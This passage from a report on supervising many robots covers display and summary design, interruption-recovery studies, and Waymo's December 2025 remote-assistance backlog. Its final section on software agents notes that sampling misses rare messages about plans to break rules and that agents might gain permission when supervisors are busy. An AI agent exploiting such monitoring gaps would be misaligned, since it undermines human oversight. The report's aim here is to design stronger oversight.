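| 3 | 14:26:05 | 2 | Mist, 88% confidence |
| 4 | 14:26:07 | 2 | Flying lower; slowing from 8 to 4 metres a second |
| 5 | 14:26:09 | 1 | Mist, 93% confidence |
| 6 | 14:26:14 | 3 | Person, 71% confidence |
| 7 | 14:26:15 | 3 | Leaving search pattern to follow person |
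| 8 | 14:26:20 | 1 | 3 minutes behind schedule |
| 9 | 14:26:24 | 3 | Person, 64% confidence |
| 10 | 14:26:31 | 2 | 4 minutes behind schedule |
| 11 | 14:26:38 | 3 | Battery low, 9 minutes of flight left |
| 12 | 14:26:45 | 4 | Mist, 55% confidence |

Messages 5 and 9 repeat earlier reports, so the software merges them with messages 1 and 6. It groups the mist with the slower flight and the delays, because mist could explain both. The battery goes first. From the flight time left and the position of the nearest replacement, the software calculates that somebody must choose a replacement within 90 seconds. The result is:

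1. Drone 3 has a low battery. Choose a replacement by 14:28:08. (1 message)
2. Drone 3 has left its search pattern to follow a possible person. (3 messages)
3. Drones 1, 2 and 4 are flying lower and slower in mist, up to 4 minutes late. (8 messages)

The summary reads well, but the third line is wrong. Drone 4 has reported mist but hasn't slowed down. The software gave the whole group an action that only two of the drones had taken. The summary also leaves out several facts:

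| Step | What the summary lost or changed | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Confidence in the sighting fell from 71% to 64% | The drone may be following something else |
| Grouping | Drone 4 hasn't slowed down and is unsure about the mist | It may be flying too fast to see anyone, and it may be the best replacement for drone 3 |
| Grouping | Drone 2 is later than the mist can explain | Something else may be wrong with it |
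| Ordering | The battery message came after the sighting | The supervisor can't see how the situation developed |
| Shortening | Exact speeds and each drone's own delay | The supervisor may need them to plan the rest of the search |

A designer can test a supposed common cause by checking whether it accounts for the whole delay. Suppose drone 2 had two minutes of its stretch left at full speed. Flying at half speed in the mist would add two minutes, but the drone is four minutes late. The mist accounts for only half the delay, so the software should report the other two minutes separately.

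Two changes to the rules would prevent the worst of these losses. When the software merges repeated reports, it should keep the newest value and show whether it has risen or fallen. It should also group robots only if they are responding to the same cause with the same action, and state any exception. The third line would then become "Drones 1 and 2 are flying lower and slower in mist. Drone 4 reports mist but has not slowed down."

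### Pairing events with actions on the map

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's redesigned drone display applies the same idea to individual drones. In their first version, a pop-up beside each drone on the map named only the event, while a separate box described the drone's response. Several students asked for something more concise, so the researchers put both in the pop-up as an event-action pair, such as "mist detected, flying lower and slower". They hoped this would reduce reading and make users less likely to attribute one drone's action to another.

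One student had found the information scattered across the screen, so the researchers also used the box to show the video frames on which the software had based its decision. A supervisor could then check the decision without looking back and forth between the map and the video.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that event-action pairs and grouped evidence both improved awareness, but they didn't test either separately. Every mission in the main study used the pairs. Viewers who also had the boxes followed fewer events than viewers who had only the labels. But the boxes added both pictures and flight details, and the pictures may have helped while the details got in the way. Testing each idea separately would require four versions of the same mission, with and without the action in the pop-up, each with and without the pictures.

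A few viewers looked at the pictures in the box instead of the live video. This saves time, but it means checking the software's decision against evidence that the software selected. If the drone mistakes a ball for a person, viewers will see the ball in the frames, but they won't see a real person whom the drone flew past a moment earlier.

When a drone needed manual control, a controller icon and a short text blinked on the screen. Six of the seven experienced viewers noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. This is encouraging, but again the study had no version without the blinking for comparison.

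The researchers recommend limiting an explanation to four critical facts, the average number of details that viewers reported correctly. Four is only a starting point for a designer's own tests. The first line of the summary above fits this limit, since it gives the drone, the problem, the decision and the deadline.

### Alarm lists and change histories

Process plants usually list alarms in order of arrival, one per row. Alarms reached a rate of 25 a minute before the Milford Haven explosion, so a screen with room for 25 rows would have shown each one for only a minute. Merging and grouping alarms would slow the list down, but operators would still have to match each row to a place in the plant.

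A change history called CHEX (Change History Explicit) addresses that second problem. *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, by two of its developers, Smallman and St. John, describes the first experiment with it. Students watched 13 or 40 aircraft on a map and reported threatening changes, such as a new course or speed. Without any aid, they correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence fell by 26% once they had tried the task, which shows that they had expected to do better.

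A plain table of changes beside the map improved students' performance. Adding red circles around the changed aircraft didn't improve it further. The CHEX table worked best. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map and all its other changes in the table, and students could also sort the rows by aircraft or type of change. With 40 aircraft, identification with CHEX was 80% faster than with no aid and 40% faster than with the circles. The links to the map probably helped, but the experiment didn't test them separately from the sorting.

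In a second experiment, reported in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes tested how well people catch up after an interruption. They divided 35 people among five displays. Each person watched about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, which averaged 36 significant changes each. Five times in each scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

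The table shows the results for three of the displays. The replay started at the beginning of the latest interruption and ran at 20 times normal speed.

| Display | Changes reported | Time to report a change made in view | Time to report a change made during an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 60% | 17 s | 23 s |
| Map with replay | 60% | 22 s | 32 s |
| Map with CHEX | 100% | 1 s | 10 s |

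The times exclude missed changes and the interruptions themselves. CHEX was still slower after an interruption, probably because the person already had several changes to report.

Replay performed surprisingly badly. In an analysis that separated easy changes from hard ones, people with the plain replay were slower than people with no aid. A two-minute interruption takes only six seconds to replay, but people used the replay more than 30 times in each scenario, or about six times per interruption. They used it as often in the last scenario as in the first, although it wasn't helping them. A supervisor who watches the aircraft move again at high speed still has to notice what changed.

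The other two displays marked changed aircraft with red triangles and a sound, one during the replay and the other as the changes happened. People with the live markers missed few changes but made more mistakes than anyone else about what had changed. The triangle showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so they had to guess. This supports naming the event in a label, as an event-action pair does, rather than just highlighting the robot.

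The experiment's 36 changes in 15 minutes equal 24 in 10 minutes, more than twice the rate that defines an alarm flood in process plants. The result is therefore relevant to alarm lists, but operators in a flood have to work out causes and act on them, whereas people in the experiment only had to report each change. The software also never missed a significant change or listed a false one, so somebody who copied every row of the table into the answers and ignored the map would have scored 100%. The experiment shows that people can use an accurate list quickly, but not that they understood what the aircraft were doing.

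### A change history that didn't help

Researchers at Université Laval in Canada tested a copy of CHEX with people who had more to do. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, 51 students defended a simulated ship. They classified aircraft as hostile, uncertain or harmless, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fired missiles at them. They also had to notice when a harmless or uncertain aircraft turned hostile. About half of the students had CHEX.

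The students with CHEX missed 14.9% of the critical changes, compared with 13.2% for those without it. Neither that difference nor the difference in speed was statistically significant. But students with CHEX rated their mental load higher (7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3), and significantly more hostile aircraft hit their ship.

The students looked at the table only about 2% of the time. They also looked more often at a changed aircraft, or its row in the table, without responding to the change. The researchers suggest that deciding whether to consult the table used up attention that the students needed for their other tasks. They write that CHEX worsened change detection, which is a stronger claim than the overall miss rates support.

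The table was also harder to use than the original. It listed all 33 changes in each four-minute scenario, about one every seven seconds, although only eight were critical. It did not distinguish the critical changes from the rest or play a sound when they appeared.

A second experiment suggests that the crowded table wasn't the whole problem. Another 39 students used the same simulation, but only had to report critical changes. This time, students with CHEX missed significantly fewer changes than those without it and reported them faster. They also rated their mental load lower, at 6.0 compared with 7.2, and looked at the table 11.5% of the time. Whether the same list helps or hinders someone can evidently depend on whether they have time to read it. Since supervisors have other work, designers should test a summary with people who are doing that work at the same time.

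The researchers propose putting the most important changes at the top, or showing changes on the radar itself. Either might help a busy supervisor, but they didn't test these versions.

### Arrows that show what has changed

A smaller aid may be enough when the supervisor watches a few readings rather than dozens of aircraft. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested 22 students on a simulated ship that a computer held in position. The students watched nine readings, such as wind strength and engine power. When an alarm went off, they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship. The right choice depended partly on how much the readings had changed.

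In half the scenarios, an arrow appeared beside any reading that had risen or fallen significantly, and stayed there. In half, the students spent about two minutes on another task just before the alarm. Each student did three scenarios in each combination:

| | Correct decisions | Response time | Workload (0–150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 50 |
| No interruption, arrows | 70% | 14.8 s (calculated) | 53 |
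| Interruption, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 79 |
| Interruption, arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67 |

The arrows restored accuracy almost to its normal level and lowered workload after an interruption. They did not help when there was no interruption, and accuracy was lower with them, though not significantly. This suggests turning such an aid on when the supervisor returns rather than leaving it on all the time.

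The evidence that the arrows saved time is weaker. Van der Kleij and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction, and the 2.5-second difference would not have been significant in a two-sided test. Students with the arrows also rated their own awareness after an interruption higher on SART.

Even with arrows, interrupted students took about nine seconds longer than those who had watched throughout. The researchers think this is because an arrow shows what changed but doesn't remind people what they were doing. A display for supervising drones could add that reminder, for instance "You were choosing a replacement for drone 3".

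### Replays and bookmarked timelines

A timeline can show when each change happened and let the supervisor return to the moments that matter instead of watching a whole replay. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues built two versions for people supervising four simulated drones. In both, icons marked events such as a new target, a new danger area or a drone changing its route. Selecting an icon displayed the map as it was at that moment. The second version could also replay any chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

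Nine students took part, three with each version and three with neither. Each session lasted 35 minutes, with six interruptions of about two minutes each, which the students spent in another room. All nine also had a message history that showed critical events in red.

Students with a timeline detected 90% of the events that had happened while they were away, compared with 75% for those without one. They did not recover significantly faster, though they tended to be quicker when the decision was complex, especially with the icons alone, and slower when it was simple. The paper also reports that simple decisions were significantly more accurate with a timeline, but the p-value was 0.102, above even the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.1. All of these results are weak evidence because there were only three people per version.

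In one scenario, a danger area appears on a drone's route while the supervisor is away, then drifts south. The current map shows only that the route is blocked. Going around the north side is better, but the supervisor needs to know which way the area has been moving to see that. A catch-up summary should therefore include the direction of a change as well as the latest position.

Some students found the timeline cluttered. They relied mainly on the icons for targets and danger areas before making a decision, and used the icons for the drones' own status only to complete their reports. Scott and colleagues recommend showing only events that are relevant to the mission's goals. In the river search, that would mean keeping the sighting and the battery on the timeline and leaving out most altitude changes.

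A follow-up gave little support to the timeline. Wan, Scott and Cummings (2007), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations*, tested 12 people who led a team of drone operators protecting a convoy, some with a timeline and some without. Five had military experience. Average recovery times, in seconds, were:

| | With timeline | Without timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Simple decision, military | 14.0 | 23.3 |
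| Simple decision, others | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Complex decision, military | 36.0 | 11.0 |
| Complex decision, others | 17.3 | 16.0 |

This time people with a timeline were faster on simple decisions and slower on complex ones, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Each average comes from only a few people, and the timeline had no significant overall effect on recovery time, accuracy or convoy safety. Yet the report's summary says the statistical analysis showed slower recovery and better decisions with the timeline.

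Only two people clicked on the timeline. Most of those who had it saw no need for it because the large screens already showed the same information. The mission may also have been too easy, since everybody made the best choice in the simple decisions and the average score was close to the maximum.

Designers can learn more from how people caught up without the timeline. Five compared the map with their memory of it, which is unreliable because of change blindness. Six also noted the time when the interruption began and later read the messages that had arrived since. Software can record when the supervisor last used the display and draw a line at that point in the message list, so that nobody has to remember the time. In *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, Sasangohar (2009) instead built the event markers into timelines that supervisors already used on the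 map display, so they had one fewer place to look.

### Summaries written by language models

Fixed rules can summarise only the kinds of message that somebody planned for. A language model can also summarise a radio note such as "boat crew can't see drone 3's light", and connect it with the drone's own messages. But its wording is less predictable. A template always puts the drone's name in the same place, while a model composes a new sentence each time and may name the wrong drone or leave a message out. The rule-based summary above gave drone 4 an action it hadn't taken, and a model can make the same mistake in equally fluent wording.

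A summary can also be out of date by the time the model finishes writing it. In the twelve-message burst, a new message arrived about every four seconds. If the model needs ten seconds to write a summary, two or three more messages will have arrived by the time it appears. The display should therefore show the time of the last message that the summary covers. The writing time also uses up part of the time that an alert can safely wait.

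Researchers can evaluate a summary of a burst of events by scoring its text or by testing the people who read it, and the results may disagree. Suppose that a burst contains 20 facts. Summary A states 18 of them correctly (90% coverage) but omits the deadline for replacing drone 3. Summary B states only 8 (40%) but includes the deadline, so it is more useful to a supervisor with 90 seconds to act. Weighting the facts by importance would make the score a better measure, but it still wouldn't show whether the supervisor found the deadline, understood it and remembered it while reading the next line.

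None of the experiments on change histories, arrows and timelines used text written by a language model. They measured reports, decisions and self-ratings, but didn't ask people directly what they understood during a burst. They are therefore weak evidence of how well a supervisor could follow a burst by reading a model's summaries, even accurate ones. A designer can test this with the same bursts and questions used for other displays, by giving one group the raw messages and another the summaries.

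### When the summary leaves out the event that matters

The main objection to summaries is that they can omit or misstate the most important event, such as a battery warning, and that fluent writing can discourage the supervisor from checking. The raw messages are slower to read, but they include the warning.

The evidence on whether people stop checking is mixed. In the Laval experiment with a single task, students with CHEX looked mostly at the table rather than the radar after a critical change. That was sensible because the table was never wrong, but it would have made an omission hard to notice. The students with Scott and colleagues' timeline usually read the message history as well, and most people in Wan and colleagues' study ignored the timeline. None of these studies deliberately left an event out, so they can't show how many people would have noticed.

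A designer can reduce the risk by using fixed rules to report some events, whatever the summary contains. These rules can print a template alert for a low battery, a sighting of a person, a lost radio link or a request for help. This protects against careless wording and omission, but only for events that have a rule and that the drone detects.

Links to the raw data let the supervisor check a line in the summary that seems doubtful. Each link should open the messages and video from just before and after the event, as well as the frame that the software chose. During a burst of events, the supervisor will have time to open only a few links. Links also don't help with events that the summary omits.

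Counts can reveal that kind of omission. The three lines above cover one, three and eight messages, which add up to the twelve received. If the total were 11, the display could show "1 message not summarised" and link to it. The software, not the language model, should count the messages, since a model that dropped a message might also miscount. But a correct total doesn't prove the summary is right. The line about mist counts all eight of its messages but is still wrong about drone 4.

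To test the summariser, the designer can run it on recorded bursts that contain known urgent events. If it includes all of about 300 such events, each from a separate burst, the designer can be 95% confident that it omits fewer than 1% of them. To test whether supervisors catch its errors, the designer can give them some summaries with an urgent event missing or assigned to the wrong drone, and measure how many supervisors notice the error before the deadline.

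The second test also allows a fair comparison with having no summary. Suppose that 70% of supervisors act in time when they read the raw messages. With a correct summary 95% do, but with a faulty one only 40%. If 98% of summaries are correct, the share who act in time is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 94%.

In this hypothetical case, the summary is much better overall, even though its errors mislead people badly. It would stay better unless more than about 45% of summaries were faulty.

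However, the average can hide the cases behind the objection. A summariser may handle mist and low batteries almost perfectly but do much worse with unfamiliar failures. If only half its summaries of those failures are correct, 67.5% of supervisors act in time, slightly fewer than with the raw messages. The designer should therefore calculate this percentage separately for each class of event, and show the raw messages for any class in which the summary does worse.

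## Planning for more events than people can handle

Summaries and well-timed alerts save a supervisor seconds or minutes, but they can't help much when hundreds of robots need an answer at almost the same time. That happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut made Waymo's driverless taxis send requests for help faster than its staff could answer them.

### Waymo's backlog of 20 December 2025

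A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and darkened its traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes a car also sends a person a request to confirm its choice. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

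The people who answer, called remote assistants, don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. Each request goes to an available assistant with the right training, and the car can accept or reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet was probably somewhat smaller in December.

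Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages in the affected area to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) says each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. Waymo had first refused to disclose the number, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The Voice also reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so each car stopped about twice on average. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stoppages as cars.

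Sources also differ on what a smaller number, 63, counts. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* lists 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, waiting for human commands. SFCTA reports that somebody had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. These are probably the same cases, so 63 is likely too low a count of the cars that blocked an intersection at some point.

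At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials also had trouble reaching Waymo. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the company was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. The mayor texted its chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine, and Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive told him that the locations he had reported were clear, and that her staff had cleared them before 7 p.m.

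### What caused the backlog

Seventy assistants who spend one minute on each request can answer 4,200 requests an hour. At that rate, they could have handled all 7,000 crossings in 100 minutes, even if every crossing had needed an answer. The outage lasted much longer than that, and the cars ask for confirmation only occasionally, so the number of crossings alone can't explain the backlog.

Several other things could explain the delays. Many requests may have come within a few minutes of each other. Some of the 70 assistants were presumably busy with cars in other cities, and some may not have had the training for these requests. A car stuck in traffic may have needed several minutes of help or sent more than one request. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how long they waited, so outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

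CBS News offers a different explanation, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. A car without a connection can't send a request, so this doesn't explain a spike in requests. It could still explain why some cars stopped, if the network failed only in parts of the city. Waymo's account doesn't mention lost connections. Waymo also told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that cars that lose contact can keep driving until they find a place to pull over. By that description, a lost connection alone should not leave a car in an intersection.

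Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that a Waymo spokesperson first blamed citywide gridlock caused by dark signals and disrupted public transport. Gridlock must account for some of the 1,593 stoppages, since human drivers were also standing still for two minutes at a time. But it probably doesn't explain why some cars had to be retrieved, because drivers caught in gridlock don't usually need that help.

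In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith adds two possibilities. The cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have had a poor system for ranking and assigning requests. He also noticed in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that can't move until another one does. Smith presents these ideas as speculation, but the blocking is a reason to treat a jam as one problem rather than ten separate requests.

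The evidence is strongest for the confirmation backlog, because Waymo acknowledged it against its own interest, telling the city's hearing in March 2026 that its system had been overwhelmed. The backlog and gridlock probably also made each other worse, because a car waiting for an answer blocks a lane and holds up traffic that includes other Waymo cars, some of which then need help too.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Afterwards it began updating the whole fleet with information about power cuts, so that cars could cross dark signals more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for firefighters and police.

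### The stoppages of July and November 2026

Waymo cars blocked San Francisco streets again in 2026, but published accounts give other causes. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio park. According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, some ran out of battery and had to be towed. On 18 November, cars stopped on flooded streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) says they apparently could not or would not drive through the water.

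Neither account mentions a backlog of requests, though there may have been one. It would be wrong to cite these incidents as evidence that Waymo's changes to confirmation requests had failed. More assistants could not have fixed a dead battery or a flooded street. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also barred Waymo from freeways on 17 November, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to construction zones on Highway 101.

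In all three stoppages, a single cause (a power cut, a crowd or a storm) affected many cars in the same area at once.

### Why staffing for average demand fails

Waymo told Senator Markey that it tracks how often its cars request help in each city and at each time of day, and staffs accordingly. This works well as long as cars need help for unrelated reasons.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 800 cars each need help once an hour on average, and each request takes an assistant one minute to answer. On average, about 13 assistants will be busy at a time. If the requests are independent, more than 20 cars will need help at once only about 3% of the time, so 20 assistants would usually be enough. But if a power cut makes all 800 cars need help at once, 20 assistants will take 40 minutes to answer them all.

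As a company grows, staffing efficiently for ordinary days leaves it more vulnerable to a common cause that makes many cars ask for help at once. With 8,000 cars, an average of about 133 assistants are busy, and 155 are enough to keep the same 3% risk. That is only 17% more than the average, compared with 50% for the small fleet, because random ups and downs partly cancel out in a large fleet. But when all 8,000 cars ask together, the last one waits 52 minutes.

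Waymo says its cars get an answer within "a matter of seconds" on average. That average can hold over a year even if hundreds of cars waited many minutes on one evening.

So a designer needs a separate staffing calculation for each single cause that could make many robots need help at once, such as a power cut or a faulty software update. Each calculation also needs to include how soon the robots would need an answer. Few organisations could afford to employ enough people for the worst case, but the calculation still shows how much of the load other remedies have to handle.

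### Comparing the remedies

The table applies five remedies to the 800 cars that send requests at once. Twenty assistants are free, each answer takes one minute unless stated otherwise, and no further requests arrive.

| Remedy | Last answer after | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 min | Waiting cars block the streets |
| Only one car in ten has to ask | 4 min | The software makes the same mistake at many intersections |
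| One three-minute decision for each group of 20 cars | 6 min | A wrong decision affects the whole group |
| Cars park by themselves while they wait | 40 min, but off the road | Too little room at the kerb; stranded passengers |
| 40 reserve assistants join after 15 minutes | 23 min | Reserves arrive late or out of practice |
| Half as many cars in service | 20 min | People lose their transport |

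The first two remedies shorten the wait most, but they do so by having people check less. Parking may prevent the most harm, even though it doesn't shorten the wait.

### Asking less and deciding for many cars at once

Waymo's main change is to drop confirmation requests. This removes a safeguard, though an imperfect one. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after an assistant gave the car incorrect information.

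Many requests may also be unnecessary. Waymo states in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers. If so, the software should remove each resolved request from the queue immediately so that nobody spends time on it.

To decide which requests to drop, a designer can check the log for how often a person's answer changed what the robot did. The check has to include unusual conditions, because a confirmation that almost never matters at a single broken signal may matter when signals are dark across a city and police officers are directing traffic. Small error rates also add up. If the software were wrong at one dark signal in 1,000, it would make about seven mistakes in 7,000 crossings.

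One person could make a single decision for all the cars instead of answering each one. For example, the cars could treat every dark signal in a district as a four-way stop until 8 p.m. The swarm commander in the army exercises supervised 100 robots in much the same way, by giving orders to groups. But the rule would be wrong at some intersections, such as one where an officer is waving traffic through, so cars still need to recognise exceptions and refer them to a person.

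A decision that applies to a group of cars should specify the area, the condition and the time when it expires. The supervisor can apply it to a few cars first and watch them for a minute before extending it to the rest. The display should keep showing that the decision is in force, or the next shift may not know why the cars have stopped sending requests.

### A safe state that needs no answer

A robot that can make itself safe while it waits gives its supervisor more time. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that if an assistant doesn't respond to a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, for any reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Covering every reason matters because a robot may easily detect a lost connection, but may go on waiting when the connection works and the staff are busy.

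Stopping isn't always safe. Under the engineering standard for automated driving, a car that can't continue should reach a "minimal risk condition." Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't may not deserve to be classified as level 4, the level at which a car shouldn't need a person to rescue it.

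A robot waiting for a person's answer needs a time limit that leaves it enough time to reach its safe state. If a car may block a lane for no more than 60 seconds and needs 40 seconds to reach the kerb, it should stop waiting and start moving after 20 seconds. In gridlock the car may not be able to move at all, so it should also ask for help before it enters an intersection.

A designer has to check that the safe state still works when every robot uses it at once. Eight hundred cars pulling over could fill bus stops and block fire hydrants, and their passengers would still have to get home. On 20 December, Waymo told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic.

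A safe state may also be temporary. Some of the cars stuck on 4 July lost power before anyone could move them. A drone uses battery while it hovers, so hovering is safe for a few minutes but not for a 40-minute queue. The next step, such as landing at a chosen spot, also has to work without a human response.

### Reserve staff and extra supervisors

After the power cut, Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, called for backup remote operations, the Cyprus Mail reported. Companies already have some arrangements of this kind. Waymo says in its letter that four centres can take over one another's work and that it can deploy additional assistants when needed. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more staff, move work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. Neither company says how quickly the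 extra people can start.

That delay largely determines how useful reserves are. In the example above, 40 reserves who join after 15 minutes cut the longest wait from 40 minutes to 23. If they took 30 minutes to join, they would shorten it by less than seven minutes. Reserves also have to stay in practice. Waymo recertifies its assistants every six months, and someone who works only in emergencies would need drills in between.

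Emergency services should have their own line to staff who can move a car. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the outage and spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. If a fire crew's call waits behind routine requests, adding staff to the general pool may not help the crew soon enough.

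Doubling the number of supervisors doesn't always double what they achieve. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs. None of the 48 had experience of the task. They sent simulated robots into buildings to look for bombs, and half of them also had robots that cleared mines outdoors. After 20 minutes, the averages were:

| | One person | Pair | Gain from the second person |
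|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, with six robots | 5 | 7.1 | 42% |
| Mines found, with 14 robots | 28 | 30.5 | 9% |

Whetten and colleagues give two reasons for the small gains, both of them limits of the task rather than of the people. There were only five buildings, so extra robots soon had nowhere useful to go. The easiest mines were near the doors, and the rest became harder to find as the search went on.

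The second person did make the work easier. With 14 robots, each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone did, and reported 27% less time pressure. That spare attention could help in a burst of events, although the experiment didn't include one.

Pairs could see each other's commands and type messages, but nobody assigned them roles. Pairs in which one person controlled most of the mine-clearing robots found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. This supports dividing the work in advance, but there were only about eight pairs, and they chose how to divide the work. Better-organised pairs may have been more likely both to divide it this way and to find more mines.

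Whetten and colleagues also ran a computer simulation in which a team of robots performed best when about half of the supervisor's capacity was free. The model assumes that any extra attention improves a robot's performance until it reaches its maximum, so spare capacity was bound to help to some extent. The 50% figure is not a target for real staffing because, as the researchers point out, it depends on their assumptions.

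Remote assistants for driverless cars may gain more from extra colleagues than these pairs did, because 800 separate questions can go to different people. The advantage shrinks when cars block one another. Two assistants working on the same jam could give conflicting advice, so one person should take charge of each jam. In the experiment, a robot that received conflicting commands followed the last one.

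### Fewer systems in service

Waymo has taken cars off the road when it had warning of a storm. It says it tracked the storm of 18 November and reduced its fleet before pausing the service (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*), but some cars still got stuck. Before the next storm, it stopped the whole Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

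Nobody forecast the power cut on 20 December, so Waymo could only withdraw cars that were already in the dark streets. Designers can still set the trigger for a withdrawal in advance. For example, the software could stop accepting new trips in a district when cars there have waited more than two minutes for remote staff to answer a request, without a manager having to notice and decide. It should let current trips finish where that is safe, because a sudden recall would send all the cars to the depot at once.

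Banning driverless cars during major events would burden the passengers who rely on them. Smith told ABC7 News (*San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026) that such a ban could work for a short time but not permanently, because a cleaner still has to get home at night and a hospital worker still has to get to the emergency room. Withdrawing driverless cars in an emergency becomes less acceptable as a city grows more dependent on them.

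### Displays that adjust to the load

Software can also change the display when the supervisor is busy. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, tested such a display on 30 people who supervised six simulated drones. Whenever a drone entered a target area, the person had until it left to look at a photograph and click to show whether the photograph contained a target. A session of about ten minutes included 170 of these tasks.

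The adaptive display showed how much time remained for each drone and changed colour when little was left. It also recommended which drone to handle next, based on the time remaining, how long the operator usually took, and where they were looking.

| | Ordinary display | Adaptive display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
| Tasks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks done correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |

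All three differences were statistically significant, but small. With the adaptive display, people were 8% faster and completed about three more tasks out of 170. Their pupils were slightly smaller, which Lim and colleagues take as a sign of lower workload.

The experiment can't show whether tracking people's gaze helped, because the adaptive display added all its features at once. People rated the recommendation, the only feature that used their gaze, as much less helpful than the colour change on the control panel. A countdown and a red warning, which need no eye tracker, might have produced the whole improvement. Practice may also have contributed. Lim and colleagues report that the order of the displays was random, but their description of the procedure puts the ordinary display first.

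The study didn't measure situation awareness, and the adaptive display didn't reduce the number of tasks. An 8% gain in speed would shorten a 40-minute queue by about three minutes, so the display can't replace the other remedies.

For a first version, the number of waiting requests is a simpler signal of overload than gaze. When that number passes a limit, the display could hide routine information and show only decisions with a deadline. Supervisors should practise with the reduced display so that they don't see it for the first time in an emergency.

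### When software agents write more than people can read

Software agents can produce more messages than the people in a control room could read. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a cyber evaluation. One person reading 70,000 short messages at five seconds each would need about 97 hours, and files would take longer.

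Reading a random sample is a reliable way to find only common things. Suppose a supervisor reads 600 of 70,000 messages, chosen at random, which takes 50 minutes. If 1% of all the messages mention a plan to break the rules, the supervisor is almost certain to see at least one. If only ten messages do, the chance is about 8%. Another program can search for such messages, but it will miss some, and the supervisor then depends on a summary.

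The remedies for driverless cars partly apply to agents. A supervisor can approve harmless actions as a class instead of one by one, and can limit how many agents run at the same time. That limit matters because adding agents is much cheaper than adding supervisors. A single fault can also trigger many alerts. If a shared database goes down, hundreds of agents may report the same error or ask for permission to work around it. Grouping those requests lets the supervisor decide once, but if the workaround is unsafe, one hasty approval lets every agent use it.

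A software agent can often reach a safe state more easily than a car can, because a paused program doesn't block a street. An unanswered request should count as denied, so that an agent can't gain permission by asking when everybody is busy. Some work can't safely stop halfway, however. An agent that pauses while moving customer records may leave them split between two places, so the designer should make it finish or undo that step before it waits. The designer should also limit what the agent can do without permission, since nobody will read most of what it writes.

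### Rules on remote supervision of driverless cars

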